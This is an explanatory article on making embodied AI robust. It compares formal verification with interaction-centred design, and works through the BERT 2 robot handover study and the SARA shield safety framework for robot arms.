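# Formal verification and interaction-centred approaches to robustness in embodied AI

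## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body or a vehicle. Examples include factory robot arms, delivery robots, drones, self-driving cars and humanoid robots. Such a system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when its sensor readings, its surroundings, its instructions or the people near it differ from what its designers expected. Engineers disagree about how to achieve this. Some rely on formal verification, in which they write a precise requirement (the specification) and prove mathematically that a model of the system meets it in every case the model allows. Others doubt that anyone can specify in advance what a person will do or want. They take an interaction-centred approach, in which the system achieves robustness by perceiving, interpreting and responding to people during the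 interaction.

Both groups took part in a small event in Singapore in January 2026. It was a "bridge" at the annual AAAI conference, one of the main meetings of AI researchers, and was titled "Making Embodied AI Reliable with Testing and Formal Verification". Bridges are meant to bring together two or more research communities, according to AIhub, a site that covers AI research. In *Call for Papers*, Ruchkin (2025), one of the bridge's four chairs, invited papers of two to four pages on making embodied AI easier to test, interpret or verify, and expected 50 to 80 participants. One of the six listed topics was robustness under sensing noise, ambiguous instructions and human-robot interaction.

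Kwok, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, address that topic but reject the event's premise. Kwok and Fernando both sat on the bridge's programme committee. They argue that people's surroundings are social and keep changing, and that people convey what they want through a mixture of speech, gaze, gesture and movement. What counts as reliable behaviour therefore depends on the situation, and reliability "only has meaning in relation to the goals and expectations of humans" who take part. On this view, a robot that hands over a screwdriver when the person meant the spanner has failed, however smoothly and safely it moved. Nobody can settle beforehand what the person will mean, so the robot has to interpret it during the task, with the person's help.

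They propose to do this through common ground, a term from the study of language for the understanding of task, surroundings and intentions that partners share and keep up to date. The robot would hold its side of the common ground in an explicit world model, a readable representation of objects, people, intentions and task steps that it maintains and people can ask about. In support, they cite earlier work, some of it their own, on robots that use pointing gestures and gaze to work out which object a person means.

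This is a position paper of a few pages with no new experiment, and its target is less clear than its opening suggests. Kwok and colleagues begin by opposing formal verification, but their conclusion criticises end-to-end learning, in which one large network turns sensor readings into robot actions and nobody can read the steps between. They argue that the reliability of such a network depends entirely on learning a verifiably correct model for every task and situation, which "might not be viable" for work with people. This is a much stronger reason to avoid black boxes than to avoid proofs, and they even count it as a merit of one of their own systems that people can verify and debug its reasoning. They also concede that their remedy has problems. Engineers have mostly had to build symbolic world models by hand, which does not scale to the real world, and a world model that serves as common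 ground must be light enough to update in real time yet rich enough to capture a social situation.

Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) replied from the verification side in June with *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, which drew on the discussions at the bridge. All four chairs were among the eleven authors. They list four basic challenges: unpredictable human behaviour, imperfect perception, changing environments and failures that arise between modules that each work well alone. They regard proving a whole robot correct as computationally intractable, so they want engineers to test the system in structured scenarios, verify its components separately and then keep checking it in operation. Each activity informs the others throughout the system's life. For instance, if a check in operation reveals that people behave in a way the designers had ruled out, the designers revise the tests and the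 proofs.

Much of this agrees with Kwok and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues accept that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is usually too ambiguous to formalise, that designers cannot list everything people might do, and that a robot should adjust to a person's attention, workload and trust, which they would estimate from signals such as eye movements and brain recordings. The two groups also share members. Weerakoon and Misra, who signed the June agenda, had built some of the gesture systems that Kwok and colleagues cite. The groups still disagree about whether to rely, when something goes wrong, on a shared understanding that person and robot can repair or on a boundary that someone has proved the robot will not cross.

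Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) spelled out the boundary in October in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. In their scheme, foundation models, which are large, general-purpose networks such as language models, may suggest interpretations, plans and draft specifications, but other software checks the results wherever correctness has a precise definition. At run time the scheme uses an older design, the Simplex architecture. A capable learned controller drives the robot while a program called a runtime monitor checks whether a specification or an assumption still holds. When one fails, control passes to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified as safe, such as one that only brakes or hovers. A shield works at the level of single actions, replacing any action it cannot verify as safe with one already verified. The learned controller therefore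 doesn't have to be correct for the robot to stay within its limits, provided that the monitor, the simple controller and the information reaching them are sound.

That proviso leads both groups to the same component. Kwok and colleagues call it an explicit world model, and Zheng and colleagues, in October, use "symbolic world model" to mean nearly the same thing. Suppose a kitchen robot's world model holds two entries, *Maria wants the blue cup* and *Maria's hand is 40 centimetres from the gripper*. The first matters most to Kwok and colleagues because it records the robot's interpretation of what Maria wants, which she can find out and correct. The second is more useful to Zheng and colleagues because a specification can refer to a distance and a monitor can check it, which neither can do with raw pixels.

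It is not obvious that one structure can do both jobs. A partner in conversation revises common ground constantly and informally, while a proof needs terms with fixed meanings, units and stated uncertainty. Both uses also depend on perception. If the camera software puts Maria's hand at 60 centimetres when it is at 40, the robot may hit her even if every later step of formal reasoning is valid. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that engineers never treat the symbolic world model as unquestionable truth. Maria will notice at once when the robot has the wrong cup, but she has no way of noticing a 20-centimetre error in its estimate of where her hand is.

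### How a proof about a robot works

Model checking is the most widely used automatic form of formal verification. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis won the Turing Award for the method, and their published award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), describes its three parts: a language for specifications, a model of the system as a set of states with the possible steps between them, and a procedure that searches the states exhaustively. If every behaviour of the model meets the specification, the search confirms it. Otherwise, most tools return a counterexample, a step-by-step run that leads to the violation. Clarke remarks that some engineers use model checkers only for the counterexamples.

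The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves around a building with two offices, a conference room, a storage room and a break-room. The robot must keep returning to both offices, visit the break-room at least once, and never be in the conference room while that room is occupied. If a state records only which room the robot is in and whether the conference room is occupied, there are ten states, few enough to check on paper.

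Suppose the robot enters the conference room when it is empty and people walk in a moment later. The robot is now in an occupied conference room, so it has broken the rule even though it did nothing foolish. A model checker would find this two-step run immediately. The designer can then bar the robot from the conference room altogether, relax the rule so that the robot must leave soon after people arrive, or assume that nobody will walk in on it. Choosing among these options raises most of the difficulties of proofs about people.

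Real systems have far more than ten states. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations, a problem called state explosion. Clever encodings of large sets of states have let model checkers handle some systems with more than 10<sup>120</sup> states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers must usually simplify the system before they can search its states. Alternatively, they can look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. Such a condition holds after any number of steps, so nobody needs to enumerate the states. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) uses this method to show that one program never puts a message into a full buffer while another program is emptying it.

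Learned controllers make both routes harder, because a deep network has no readable structure from which to build an invariant or a small model. The October paper by Zheng and colleagues cites some progress, namely tools that verify networks of the size robots use for perception and control, and a proof about a learned emergency-braking controller combined with a model of the vehicle's motion. These methods do not extend to large foundation models, so Zheng and colleagues propose verifying the parts around those models instead.

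A property proved of a model holds for the real system only if the model is faithful. Sifakis observed in the 2009 lecture that engineers could generate exact models fairly easily for computer chips and less easily for software, but could not yet model systems that combine the two in comparable detail. For a person standing next to the machine, engineers have no design documents from which to build a model.

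### "Never" and "eventually"

Lamport also introduced a distinction that runs through the whole field. A safety property is a requirement that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a requirement that something must happen. "The arm never strikes anyone" is a safety property, and "the cup eventually reaches the table" is a liveness property. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about change over time, expresses them in two short formulas:

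G ¬collision

F delivered

G ("globally") means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some future moment", and ¬ means "not". Combining G and F gives most of the requirements that robot designers need. For example, G (request ⇒ F response) means that every request gets a response, however late.

A specification with only one of the two kinds of property is nearly useless. A robot that never moves satisfies most safety properties but does nothing useful. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car merging onto a motorway. The safest policy is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but on a busy road the car would wait all day.

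The two kinds also differ in whether an observer can detect a violation. A collision happens at a definite moment, so a runtime monitor can detect it or, preferably, detect that one is close. No finite record can show that a robot has violated F delivered, because the robot might still deliver the cup later. Robot specifications therefore often use signal temporal logic, which adds deadlines and measured quantities. F<sub>[0,5]</sub> delivered means delivery within five seconds, which a monitor can check once the five seconds have passed.

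The same logic can grade a movement instead of only passing or failing it. If the arm must stay more than 0.5 metres from the person, a run whose closest approach was 0.62 metres scores +0.12, and one whose closest approach was 0.45 metres scores −0.05. Specialists call this number "robustness". It measures the margin on one requirement, so a robot can score well while failing badly at everything its designers left out of the formula.

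A formula can fail to express the requirement its designer intended. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in the tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe a mobile robot that must, among other things, avoid an epoxy floor. The printed formula ends in ¬G epoxy, which literally means "it is not the case that the robot is always on the epoxy". A robot that crosses the floor every hour satisfies this as long as it is sometimes off the epoxy. The intended requirement is G ¬epoxy, "the robot is never on the epoxy". If experts can make this mistake in a teaching example, a designer can make it in a product, and a model checker would then certify behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the requirement. Tools can detect a specification that contradicts itself, but it is harder to establish that one is complete, and Sifakis noted that his field had no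 agreed account of what completeness means.

### Assumptions

The conference-room robot can keep its rule only if nobody walks in on it, or if it never enters. A proof that takes the first way out rests on an assumption, a condition on the robot, the surroundings or the person without which the guarantee does not hold. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes such conditions explicit. In the form that Tumova and colleagues describe for robot controllers, the designer proves

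φ<sub>e</sub> ⇒ φ<sub>g</sub>

where φ<sub>e</sub> collects the assumptions about the robot and its environment and φ<sub>g</sub> the goals. The arrow is an ordinary logical implication, and an implication is true whenever its left side is false. So if somebody does walk in on the robot, the formula holds no matter what the robot does next. The theorem remains perfectly correct and no longer protects anyone in the room.

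Interaction-centred researchers can fairly object here, since behaviour that a model treats as unexpected may be common among people. Much then depends on the human model, the description of what a person may do or is likely to do that a robot or a proof relies on. Suppose the model allows a person to move in any direction at up to two metres a second. After half a second the person could be anywhere within a metre of the starting point, and this disc is the person's reachable set. A robot that keeps out of it is safe from nearly every pedestrian, but it will also stall in every corridor. A narrower model, which assumes that people keep walking in the same direction, leaves the robot room to work, but the assumption fails when someone turns round.

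Assume-guarantee reasoning can also divide a large system into parts. For example, if the perception module guarantees an error of less than ten centimetres in adequate light, and the motion planner guarantees a safe distance when that error is less than ten centimetres, together they guarantee a safe distance in adequate light. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers who replace one learned component need not verify the whole system again if they can show that the new component meets the same obligations. Their programme relies heavily on this method, which has a mixed record. Sifakis judged in 2009 that it had not met initial expectations, partly because finding suitable assumptions could take as much work as verifying the system in one piece.

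When an assumption fails in operation, a runtime monitor usually detects the failure and the robot then moves to a fail-safe state, which it can always reach and safely remain in. Standing still is generally a suitable fail-safe state for a wheeled delivery robot, but it is less suitable for a rehabilitation robot holding a patient upright.

### Four techniques, and what people do to them

Kress-Gazit and colleagues, fifteen researchers from robotics, human-robot interaction and formal methods, describe the available techniques after a seminar. They rank four of them from most to least exhaustive. The less exhaustive techniques need less computation and can handle more realism.

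Synthesis is the most demanding approach. Software generates the controller directly from the specification, so the controller is correct by construction, but only for a coarse abstraction of the world. The software may also find no controller that meets the specification, which is useful to know before building the robot. Formal verification takes an existing design and either proves that every behaviour of the model meets the specification or produces a counterexample. Runtime monitoring checks only the execution in progress. It can trigger a shutdown in time, but it proves nothing about later executions. Testing, in simulation or with a physical robot, can handle the most complex and realistic systems but provides no guarantee. Even the aggressive form that Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, in which software searches for an input that makes the system fail, provides none, because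 failing to find such an input does not prove that none exists.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues expect engineers to combine these techniques, since none is sufficient alone. They also state that verifying a complete human-robot system is unrealistic. Verification researchers had therefore already accepted the premise from which Kwok and colleagues argued six years later, in 2026. But Kress-Gazit and colleagues drew a different conclusion from it. They reasoned that stating assumptions becomes more valuable when a complete proof is out of reach, because it shows where a guarantee ends and helps designers build robots that degrade gracefully beyond that point.

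Kress-Gazit and colleagues name three difficulties that people create. The first is writing the specification. Positions and speeds are not enough to express that a rehabilitation robot should help a patient without helping too much, or that a robot should seem safe to the person beside it as well as be safe. It is also unclear what should count as failure, since mistakes range from coming a little too close, which is a small social gaffe, to dropping an object that robot and person are carrying together, which may spoil their cooperation for a long time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found very few formal specifications in the literature on human-robot interaction, where researchers had rarely defined "correct" behaviour.

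People also adapt to the robot. As they grow familiar with it, they operate it less cautiously, cutting corners and steering it closer to obstacles, and as they come to trust its autonomy, they supply less control input. An assumption about their behaviour that held in the first week may therefore be false by the third month, possibly because the robot has performed well. The robot may be adapting at the same time, so that each pushes the other towards habits that no designer chose. A proof that assumes a fixed human model cannot account for these changes, and an afternoon's trial is too short to reveal them, so they are a problem for both formal verification and interaction-centred approaches.

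People also vary far more than robots of the same type do. They differ in age, ability, background and expectations, and the same person can differ between morning and evening. A single crude model is sometimes enough. For example, driver-assistance systems can detect sleepiness from a fixed stare or a lack of eye movement because nearly everyone shows these signs when sleepy. But a therapy robot has to judge how much a particular patient can do unaided, so its designer must decide how far to personalise both the model and the specification, and each refinement adds to the work needed for any proof.

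General arguments will not settle how far either approach can go, because each side can always cite a case that supports it. It is more useful to ask what the designers of a particular machine guaranteed, under which assumptions, and what happened when real people or real hardware were involved. If the system has a proof, those results show whether the proof's assumptions held in practice. Designers of interaction-centred systems often guarantee nothing, so all the evidence for robustness has to come from trials with people.

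## A robot handing an object to a person: proof, simulation and trials compared

A handover is about the simplest task a robot and a person can do together. It takes only a few seconds, but if the robot lets go too early, the object falls, and if it lets go too late, the person is left tugging at a closed hand. In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) checked one robot's handover by formal verification, by simulation and in trials with volunteers. The three methods disagreed at first, and the researchers looked for the reasons.

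In corroborative verification and validation, engineers check the same requirement by several methods. Where the results differ, they look for a mistake in a model, in the wording of the requirement or in a software tool. They correct it and check again until the results agree or the money runs out. They combine methods because, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues also say, the more exhaustive a method is, the less realism it can handle.

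The robot, BERT 2, is the upper half of a humanoid at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In the full scenario it helps a person assemble a table, so it hands over a table leg. The person signals the robot to start, and BERT 2 picks up the leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg and pulls on it gently. A motion-tracking system estimates whether the person's head is turned towards the leg and whether a hand is on it, while small shifts in the robot's fingers show whether the person is taking the weight. BERT 2 should open its hand if all three checks succeed within a time limit, and otherwise keep hold of the leg.

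### The requirements and the model

Webster and colleagues wrote eight requirements, drawing on international standards for industrial, personal-care and collaborative robots. The main one is that handovers must succeed in at least 95% of attempts in a factory, or at least 60% in a research laboratory. The robot must hand over the leg if, and only if, the person is ready. It must reach a decision within a set time, and it must always release the leg, decide not to release it or time out. The remaining three requirements concern movement. The robot must not close its hand when the person is too near, must start at restricted speed, and must keep its hand below 250 millimetres a second within 10 centimetres of the person.

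Ordinary model checking answers yes or no. Probabilistic model checking attaches probabilities to the steps a model can take and calculates how likely a requirement is to hold across all its possible runs. Tumova and colleagues mention logics of this type as useful for robots with imprecise sensors, which BERT 2 certainly has. In the notation of PRISM, the model checker that the researchers used, the factory requirement is roughly

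P<sub>≥0.95</sub> (F handoverSuccessful)

This formula means that the handover eventually succeeds with a probability of at least 0.95. As Webster and colleagues point out, the model counts a handover as successful once the robot has opened its hand, even if the person then drops the leg.

The model is a set of automata that run side by side, each made up of states and rules for moving between them. One represents the robot, another the person, and a third is a clock that counts in tenths of a second. Six smaller ones represent the person's gaze, pull and hand position and the three sensors that measure them. The model takes about 300 lines of code. The first version had 42,960 states, and a laptop took about 37 seconds to build it and a fifth of a second to answer the question about success.

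All the uncertainty in that version lies in the sensors. Each one is right 95% of the time, a figure the researchers guessed because they had no measurements or hardware specifications. The automaton for the person includes a rule for losing interest and leaving the task, but its probability is zero, and the modelled person always looks, pulls and holds correctly. Webster and colleagues did this deliberately, to study the robot's reliability in what they call the typical use case, where the person knows the robot and wants the handover to work. They think it extremely unlikely that a module of this kind will ever capture the full complexity of human behaviour, but they argue that a coarse model is still better than none.

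### Nearly certain, then 80 in 100

PRISM calculated a success probability of 0.9999948. Each of the modelled robot's three sensors is wrong one time in twenty, but the probability is still high because the robot can keep trying. It fails only if it runs out of time, after 100 seconds.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the robot reads all three sensors together and tries again whenever any of them is wrong. One try succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, about 0.857, and fails with probability 0.143. If each try is independent of the last, the chance of success within *n* tries is

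1 − 0.143<sup>n</sup>

which is 0.98 after two tries and more than 0.9999 after five. Better sensors would hardly change the result, and neither would somewhat worse ones.

The researchers then ran the robot's real control code in a physics simulator, with a simplified head and hand in place of the person. The leg sometimes slipped out of the robot's grip while the robot was picking it up or carrying it, which the formal model did not include. The simulator's automatic check would also have missed the slip, because it began only after the sensors had reported that the person was ready. After the researchers changed the check to start when the robot grasps the leg, 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded.

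The researchers then had the real BERT 2 pick up and carry the leg 100 times, and it dropped the leg three times. The simulator had also shown the robot dropping the leg, but at nearly seven times the observed rate. They later improved the simulator by replacing placeholder values for properties such as the object's weight distribution and surface with more realistic estimates.

The table adds this 3% to the simplified example. Its last column also assumes a one-in-five chance that the person gives up after each failed try. That figure is invented, since nobody measured how patient people are with BERT 2.

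| Tries allowed | Sensor errors only | Plus a 3% chance of dropping the leg | Plus a person who may walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| 6 | 99.999% | 97.0% | 93.9% |

Retrying cannot recover a dropped leg, so the third column never rises above 97%. The last column levels off below 94%, so the robot no longer meets the factory requirement however long it waits. If only one person in ten gave up after each failed try, the figure would be 95.4% and the robot would just pass. Whether the robot passes therefore depends on the rate at which people give up, which the original model set to zero.

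PRISM calculated 0.9999948 correctly. It examined every run of the model, but the model did not allow the leg to fall. An exhaustive search covers only the events that somebody thought to include. This is the study's best evidence for the interaction-centred side's suspicion of proofs, although the missing event was an ordinary mechanical fault, unrelated to human ambiguity.

### Ten volunteers

For the trials, the researchers asked ten adults to complete ten handovers each. Eight worked in robotics: three postgraduate students, four postdoctoral researchers and an entrepreneur. All ten received clear instructions and practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. Seven needed more than three practice runs, so they must have failed at least once while learning, and the result does not count those failures.

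After practice, 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded. The researchers used video and sensor logs to find out why the other twelve failed. In seven, the person pulled on the leg too gently for the robot to detect. In three, the motion-tracking system briefly lost the leg and put it in the wrong place, so the person's hand did not seem to be on it. In the other two, the robot dropped the leg.

A success rate of 88% easily meets the laboratory requirement but misses the factory one. With 100 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%, so the miss is probably not due to chance. It is much less clear how well the rate would hold for other people. One volunteer, a postdoctoral roboticist, accounted for four of the twelve failures. The two people with no experience of robots had four failures in 20 attempts, against eight in 80 for everyone else, though two of their four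 were dropped legs. Webster and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of experience, but with only two novices their test could hardly have detected one. They acknowledge that a larger group might reveal weak effects and describe 88% as the rate for the typical use case only.

### Bringing the methods into agreement

The researchers used the observed failures to tune the simulator. They made its tracking system misplace the leg in 3.1% of readings, and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error until the failure rate looked about right. In 500 new runs, 439 handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

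One of the 500 simulated runs crashed because the robot's motion-planning software did not respond in time and the control code had no instructions for that situation. The computer running the simulation may have been overloaded, so the crash might never happen on the real robot, but the researchers cautiously treated it as a real fault with a rate of 0.2%. A fault that rare could easily go unseen in a hundred trials with people.

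Correcting the formal model took longer. The researchers first replaced the guessed sensor accuracies with the measured ones, but the success probability barely changed, at 0.9999954. The model was wrong because it treated each repeated reading as an independent chance, whereas the measured rates described whole handovers. In the trials, when someone pulled too gently, the robot did not get many independent chances to notice, and the attempt failed. When the researchers changed the model to read each sensor once per handover, the success probability fell to 90.0%. Adding a 2% chance of a dropped leg lowered it to 88.2%, and adding the planning crash lowered it to 88.0%.

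The dropped leg, which first exposed the problem, accounted for about two percentage points of the model's error, and the assumption of independent readings for ten. Dixon, one of the researchers, lists both gaps in a later talk, *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, noting that the simulation revealed the dropped leg but only the trials with people revealed the sensing failures.

The final figures of 88.0% from the model, 87.8% from simulation and 88.0% from the trials look like three witnesses telling the same story. They are not independent, however. The revised model's answer is just the product of four rates,

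0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

and the first three come from the trials with which it agrees. They are the proportions of handovers in which the pressure sensor worked, the tracking system worked and the grip held. The match to the first decimal place is partly luck as well. Multiplying the rates treats the two kinds of sensing failure as independent, which raises the result by about 0.2 points, and the planning crash, which never occurred in the trials, takes 0.2 points off again. Webster and colleagues report the average as 87.9% ± 0.1%, which describes how closely the three numbers agree. The uncertainty about BERT 2's true success rate is many times larger.

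The researchers concede that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate. Simulation added a good deal by revealing the dropped leg before any volunteer arrived and the crash afterwards. The formal model did not reveal any of the faults they found in the robot, but they generated some of the simulated tests by exploring a formal model of the interaction. The formal model's overconfident answer was also useful, because they looked for the cause when it disagreed with the other results.

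Designers could also use a corrected model to test changes to the robot before building them. The model has 15,623 states, and PRISM can recalculate the success rate in a fraction of a second, whereas one simulated handover takes 69 seconds. Webster and colleagues suggest filtering the sensor readings, improving the grip and adding ways to recover from faults. An interaction-centred designer would probably start by having the robot say "please pull a little harder". Ten of the twelve failures in the trials were sensing failures, and as a rough estimate, the spoken prompt would have to turn seven of them into successes to reach the 95% that a factory needs.

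### What "ready" means

The researchers compared the methods in depth only for the success rate. They checked the other requirements in a single round, and the methods' results for those still disagree.

One requirement is that the robot must hand over the table leg if the person is ready. BERT 2 met it in all 446 simulation runs where it applied, but in only 88 of 98 trials. The simulator's check counted the person as ready when the robot's sensors indicated it, whereas the trials counted the person as ready when an observer could see that they were. In the other ten trials, the robot did not release the leg to a person who was ready and holding it, though its behaviour was correct according to its sensors. The later formal check used the person's actual gaze, pull and hand position, and gave 88.0%. This is a very simple case of the misunderstanding that Kwok and colleagues worry about.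 A formula can express it if it refers to the person's state rather than the robot's estimate of that state.

The opposite requirement, that the robot must not let go when the person isn't ready, matters more for safety. PRISM calculated a probability of 1.0 that the robot meets it. But the modelled person always holds the leg properly, and the revised model's sensors never report readiness by mistake, because no such error occurred in the trials. None could have, since every volunteer was ready every time. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether a careless or distracted person could mislead BERT 2 into dropping the leg. The robot passed all 53 simulated runs in which the requirement applied, but the sensors' reports again determined whether the person counted as ready.

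The clearest safety fault was that BERT 2 broke the requirement to start at restricted speed. It did so in 20 of the 98 trials where the researchers could check, according to their table of results (their text swaps the passes and failures), and in 63 of 500 simulations. The robot sometimes moved too fast while returning to its starting position, and Webster and colleagues recommend a speed limit for that movement to prevent dangerous collisions. The formal model could not have revealed this fault because it contains no speeds or distances, and adding them would have made it larger and slower to check. Dixon concludes that formal verification may not be the best technique for requirements about speed or closeness. The simulation could not test the speed limit at close range because the simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot. In the trials people often came that close,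 and the robot kept to the limit in all 90 cases.

### Later work on joint tasks

Helping someone put on a jacket is a harder joint task than handing over a table leg, because the person moves, talks and may change their mind while the robot is touching them. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) took 146 requirements that earlier researchers had derived from an analysis of what can go wrong in robot-assisted dressing, and rewrote them in structured English that software translates into temporal logic. After they split some and merged duplicates, 117 remained.

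These requirements cover far more human behaviour than the BERT 2 model does. They deal with people who move into the robot's path, people the tracking system has lost, incomplete spoken commands, background noise, and a person who asks for a garment they are already wearing. Around 70% of the requirements either require the robot to respond immediately to some event or require one thing to happen before another.

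Writing the rules out formally exposed problems that are easy to miss in prose. One rule had the robot confirm a command immediately whenever the situation was ambiguous or risky. Two others required it to use several channels of communication before confirming when speech was incomplete or the room was too noisy. In a noisy room with an unclear command, no robot could reliably obey all three. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a rewording but do not report whether it removed the conflict. The software also found that, in most of the categories it checked, nobody had specified the starting situation, so some requirements failed at the first instant.

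A specialist drew on experience with dressing experiments to replace vague words in the requirements with numbers. "Timely" corrective action became action within 30 seconds. Detecting possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot that misses one possible collision in ten can still comply. The requirement to pause and remind the person to keep still applies only once the robot has detected a possible collision, so it has the same dependence on sensing that caused problems for BERT 2.

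Chakraborty and colleagues have a richer list of what people do, but they have not yet verified a robot against it. They checked whether the requirements are consistent with one another, which doesn't need a model of how a person behaves or how often. They cite Lestingi and colleagues, whose formal models of service tasks represent people more realistically. These models treat both robots and people as hybrid automata, which combine distinct steps with quantities that change continuously. Such models can include a person's physical condition and mistakes. Lestingi and colleagues estimate the chance of success from many random runs of the model, giving up exhaustive search for the added realism.

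Most other recent work on joint tasks either models the person in detail or includes a rigorous check, but not both. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) describes a planner that chooses the robot's actions by taking into account the person's emotion and current activity, their distance from the robot, and who has committed to which task. The paper gives no proofs about those actions, and the planner has to stay small because models of its type take a lot of computation to solve. *R2HandoverSim* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots that hand objects to people, represents the person only as a hand that appears in a random position and then stays still. It does test whether the robot's grip leaves free the part of the object that the person needs to hold, which the BERT 2 requirements left out.

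*A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (Faris, Tadeja and Forni, 2025) studies handovers in the other direction, from person to robot, and concentrates on adjusting to the person. The controller keeps correcting the robot's movement as the object shifts or turns. It succeeded in every test in which the object moved at random and the robot started from a random position. The paper offers no proof, so the evidence covers only the movements tested. A user study with 16 people examined which control settings and augmented-reality displays people prefer, not how often the handover would fail with people who had never practised it.

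## A robot arm proved to stay below injury limits

The formal model of BERT 2 contained no speeds or distances, and Dixon doubted that formal verification suited requirements about them. Engineers at the Technical University of Munich have written a proof that is mostly about speeds and distances. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) describe SARA shield (safe autonomous human-robot collaboration through reachability analysis), a program that sits between a robot arm and the software that controls it. That software can be a learned network that nobody can inspect. The shield doesn't restrict the arm's movement until the arm could touch someone, and from then on it keeps the arm's energy below a limit for the body part at risk. The shield needs to know where the person's limbs are but not what the person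 wants, so the ambiguity that worries Kwok and colleagues doesn't arise.

### What the safety standards allow

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, lets a robot share space with people in two ways. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before anyone can reach it. Factories usually do this with a light curtain, which stops the robot when somebody crosses it. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch someone while moving if the contact's force, pressure or energy stays within limits. A companion document for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, gives such limits for each part of the body. According to *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), ISO/TS 15066 counts only stopping as a safe action for a robot in contact with a person.

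SARA shield uses injury limits expressed as energy. For blunt surfaces, the ISO limit is 0.49 joules for a hand, 1.6 for the chest and 0.11 for the face. A 100-gram apple has about 0.49 joules after falling half a metre, and about 0.11 after falling 11 centimetres.

The standard distinguishes the first half-second of a contact, when the force peaks, from the sustained pressure that may follow if the robot has trapped someone. SARA shield limits only the initial impact. An arm that stops may keep pressing on a trapped hand, so another mechanism has to detect the trapped hand and relieve the pressure.

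### One control cycle

On the real arm, the shield repeats the same procedure about 167 times a second. It first computes the person's reachable set. A motion-tracking system supplies the position of each body part, and the shield surrounds each part with a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) containing every place that part could get to in the time considered. The calculation assumes that no part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres a second, and it allows for the largest possible measuring error and delay. Such sets can't be computed exactly in general, so the capsules are deliberately too big. This may slow the robot needlessly, but it can't make the shield miss a collision. The shield also draws capsules around the links of the arm, which fit much more tightly because the arm's upcoming path is known.

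The shield then keeps only the first time step of the motion the controller requested and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a stop along the same path. It checks this whole sequence against the person's capsules. If the sequence passes, the arm takes the step; otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last sequence that passed.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, had already explained why this keeps people safe indefinitely. They argue by induction that the arm always has a checked way to stop. The arm starts at rest, which counts as a fail-safe state, and moves only when the shield has checked both the next step and a way to stop after it. While the arm takes that step, the shield checks the following one. If that check fails, the arm can still use the braking manoeuvre that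 was checked earlier. The guarantee therefore holds at every step, even though no single check extends beyond the time the arm needs to brake. The argument requires a machine that is safe when it stands still, which rules out a humanoid that would topple.

The induction does not depend on how the controller chooses its motions, so the shield avoids the need to verify a large network. The shield is a form of the Simplex architecture that Zheng and colleagues recommend.

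### The price of never touching anyone

Thumm and Althoff's version allowed no contact at all, so its check passed only if the capsules of person and robot did not meet. To see what that costs, suppose the gripper moves at 1 metre a second straight towards a person, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. (These are illustrative figures for no particular robot.) Braking takes 0.2 seconds, so the arm comes to rest after 0.3 seconds. Meanwhile the person can advance

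1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m

and the gripper travels

1 × 0.1 + 1<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 5) = 0.20 m

With 2 centimetres added for measurement error, the system must start to react when the person is 70 centimetres away. Slowing the gripper to 0.25 metres a second only reduces this to 29 centimetres, because the person can still move 24 centimetres before the robot arm stops. The real shield calculates the distance for every human limb and robot link using their actual directions of travel, so a robot arm that is moving away can pass much closer. Even so, a person working at the same table will often cause it to stop.

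### Clamped and free contact

The 2024 version therefore permits contact but limits its energy. How much energy is harmless depends on whether the body part can move away. A hand struck in mid-air recoils, but a hand clamped between the arm and a table cannot. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which the safe force was up to 20 times higher for free contact than for clamped contact.

For each link, each body part and each short interval of the planned motion, the shield requires one of three conditions: the capsules don't meet; clamping is impossible and the energy is below the limit for free contact; or clamping is possible and the energy is below the limit for clamped contact. If any interval fails, the shield rejects the whole sequence. It calculates the energy only at the beginning and end of each interval, so it relies on the energy not peaking higher in between.

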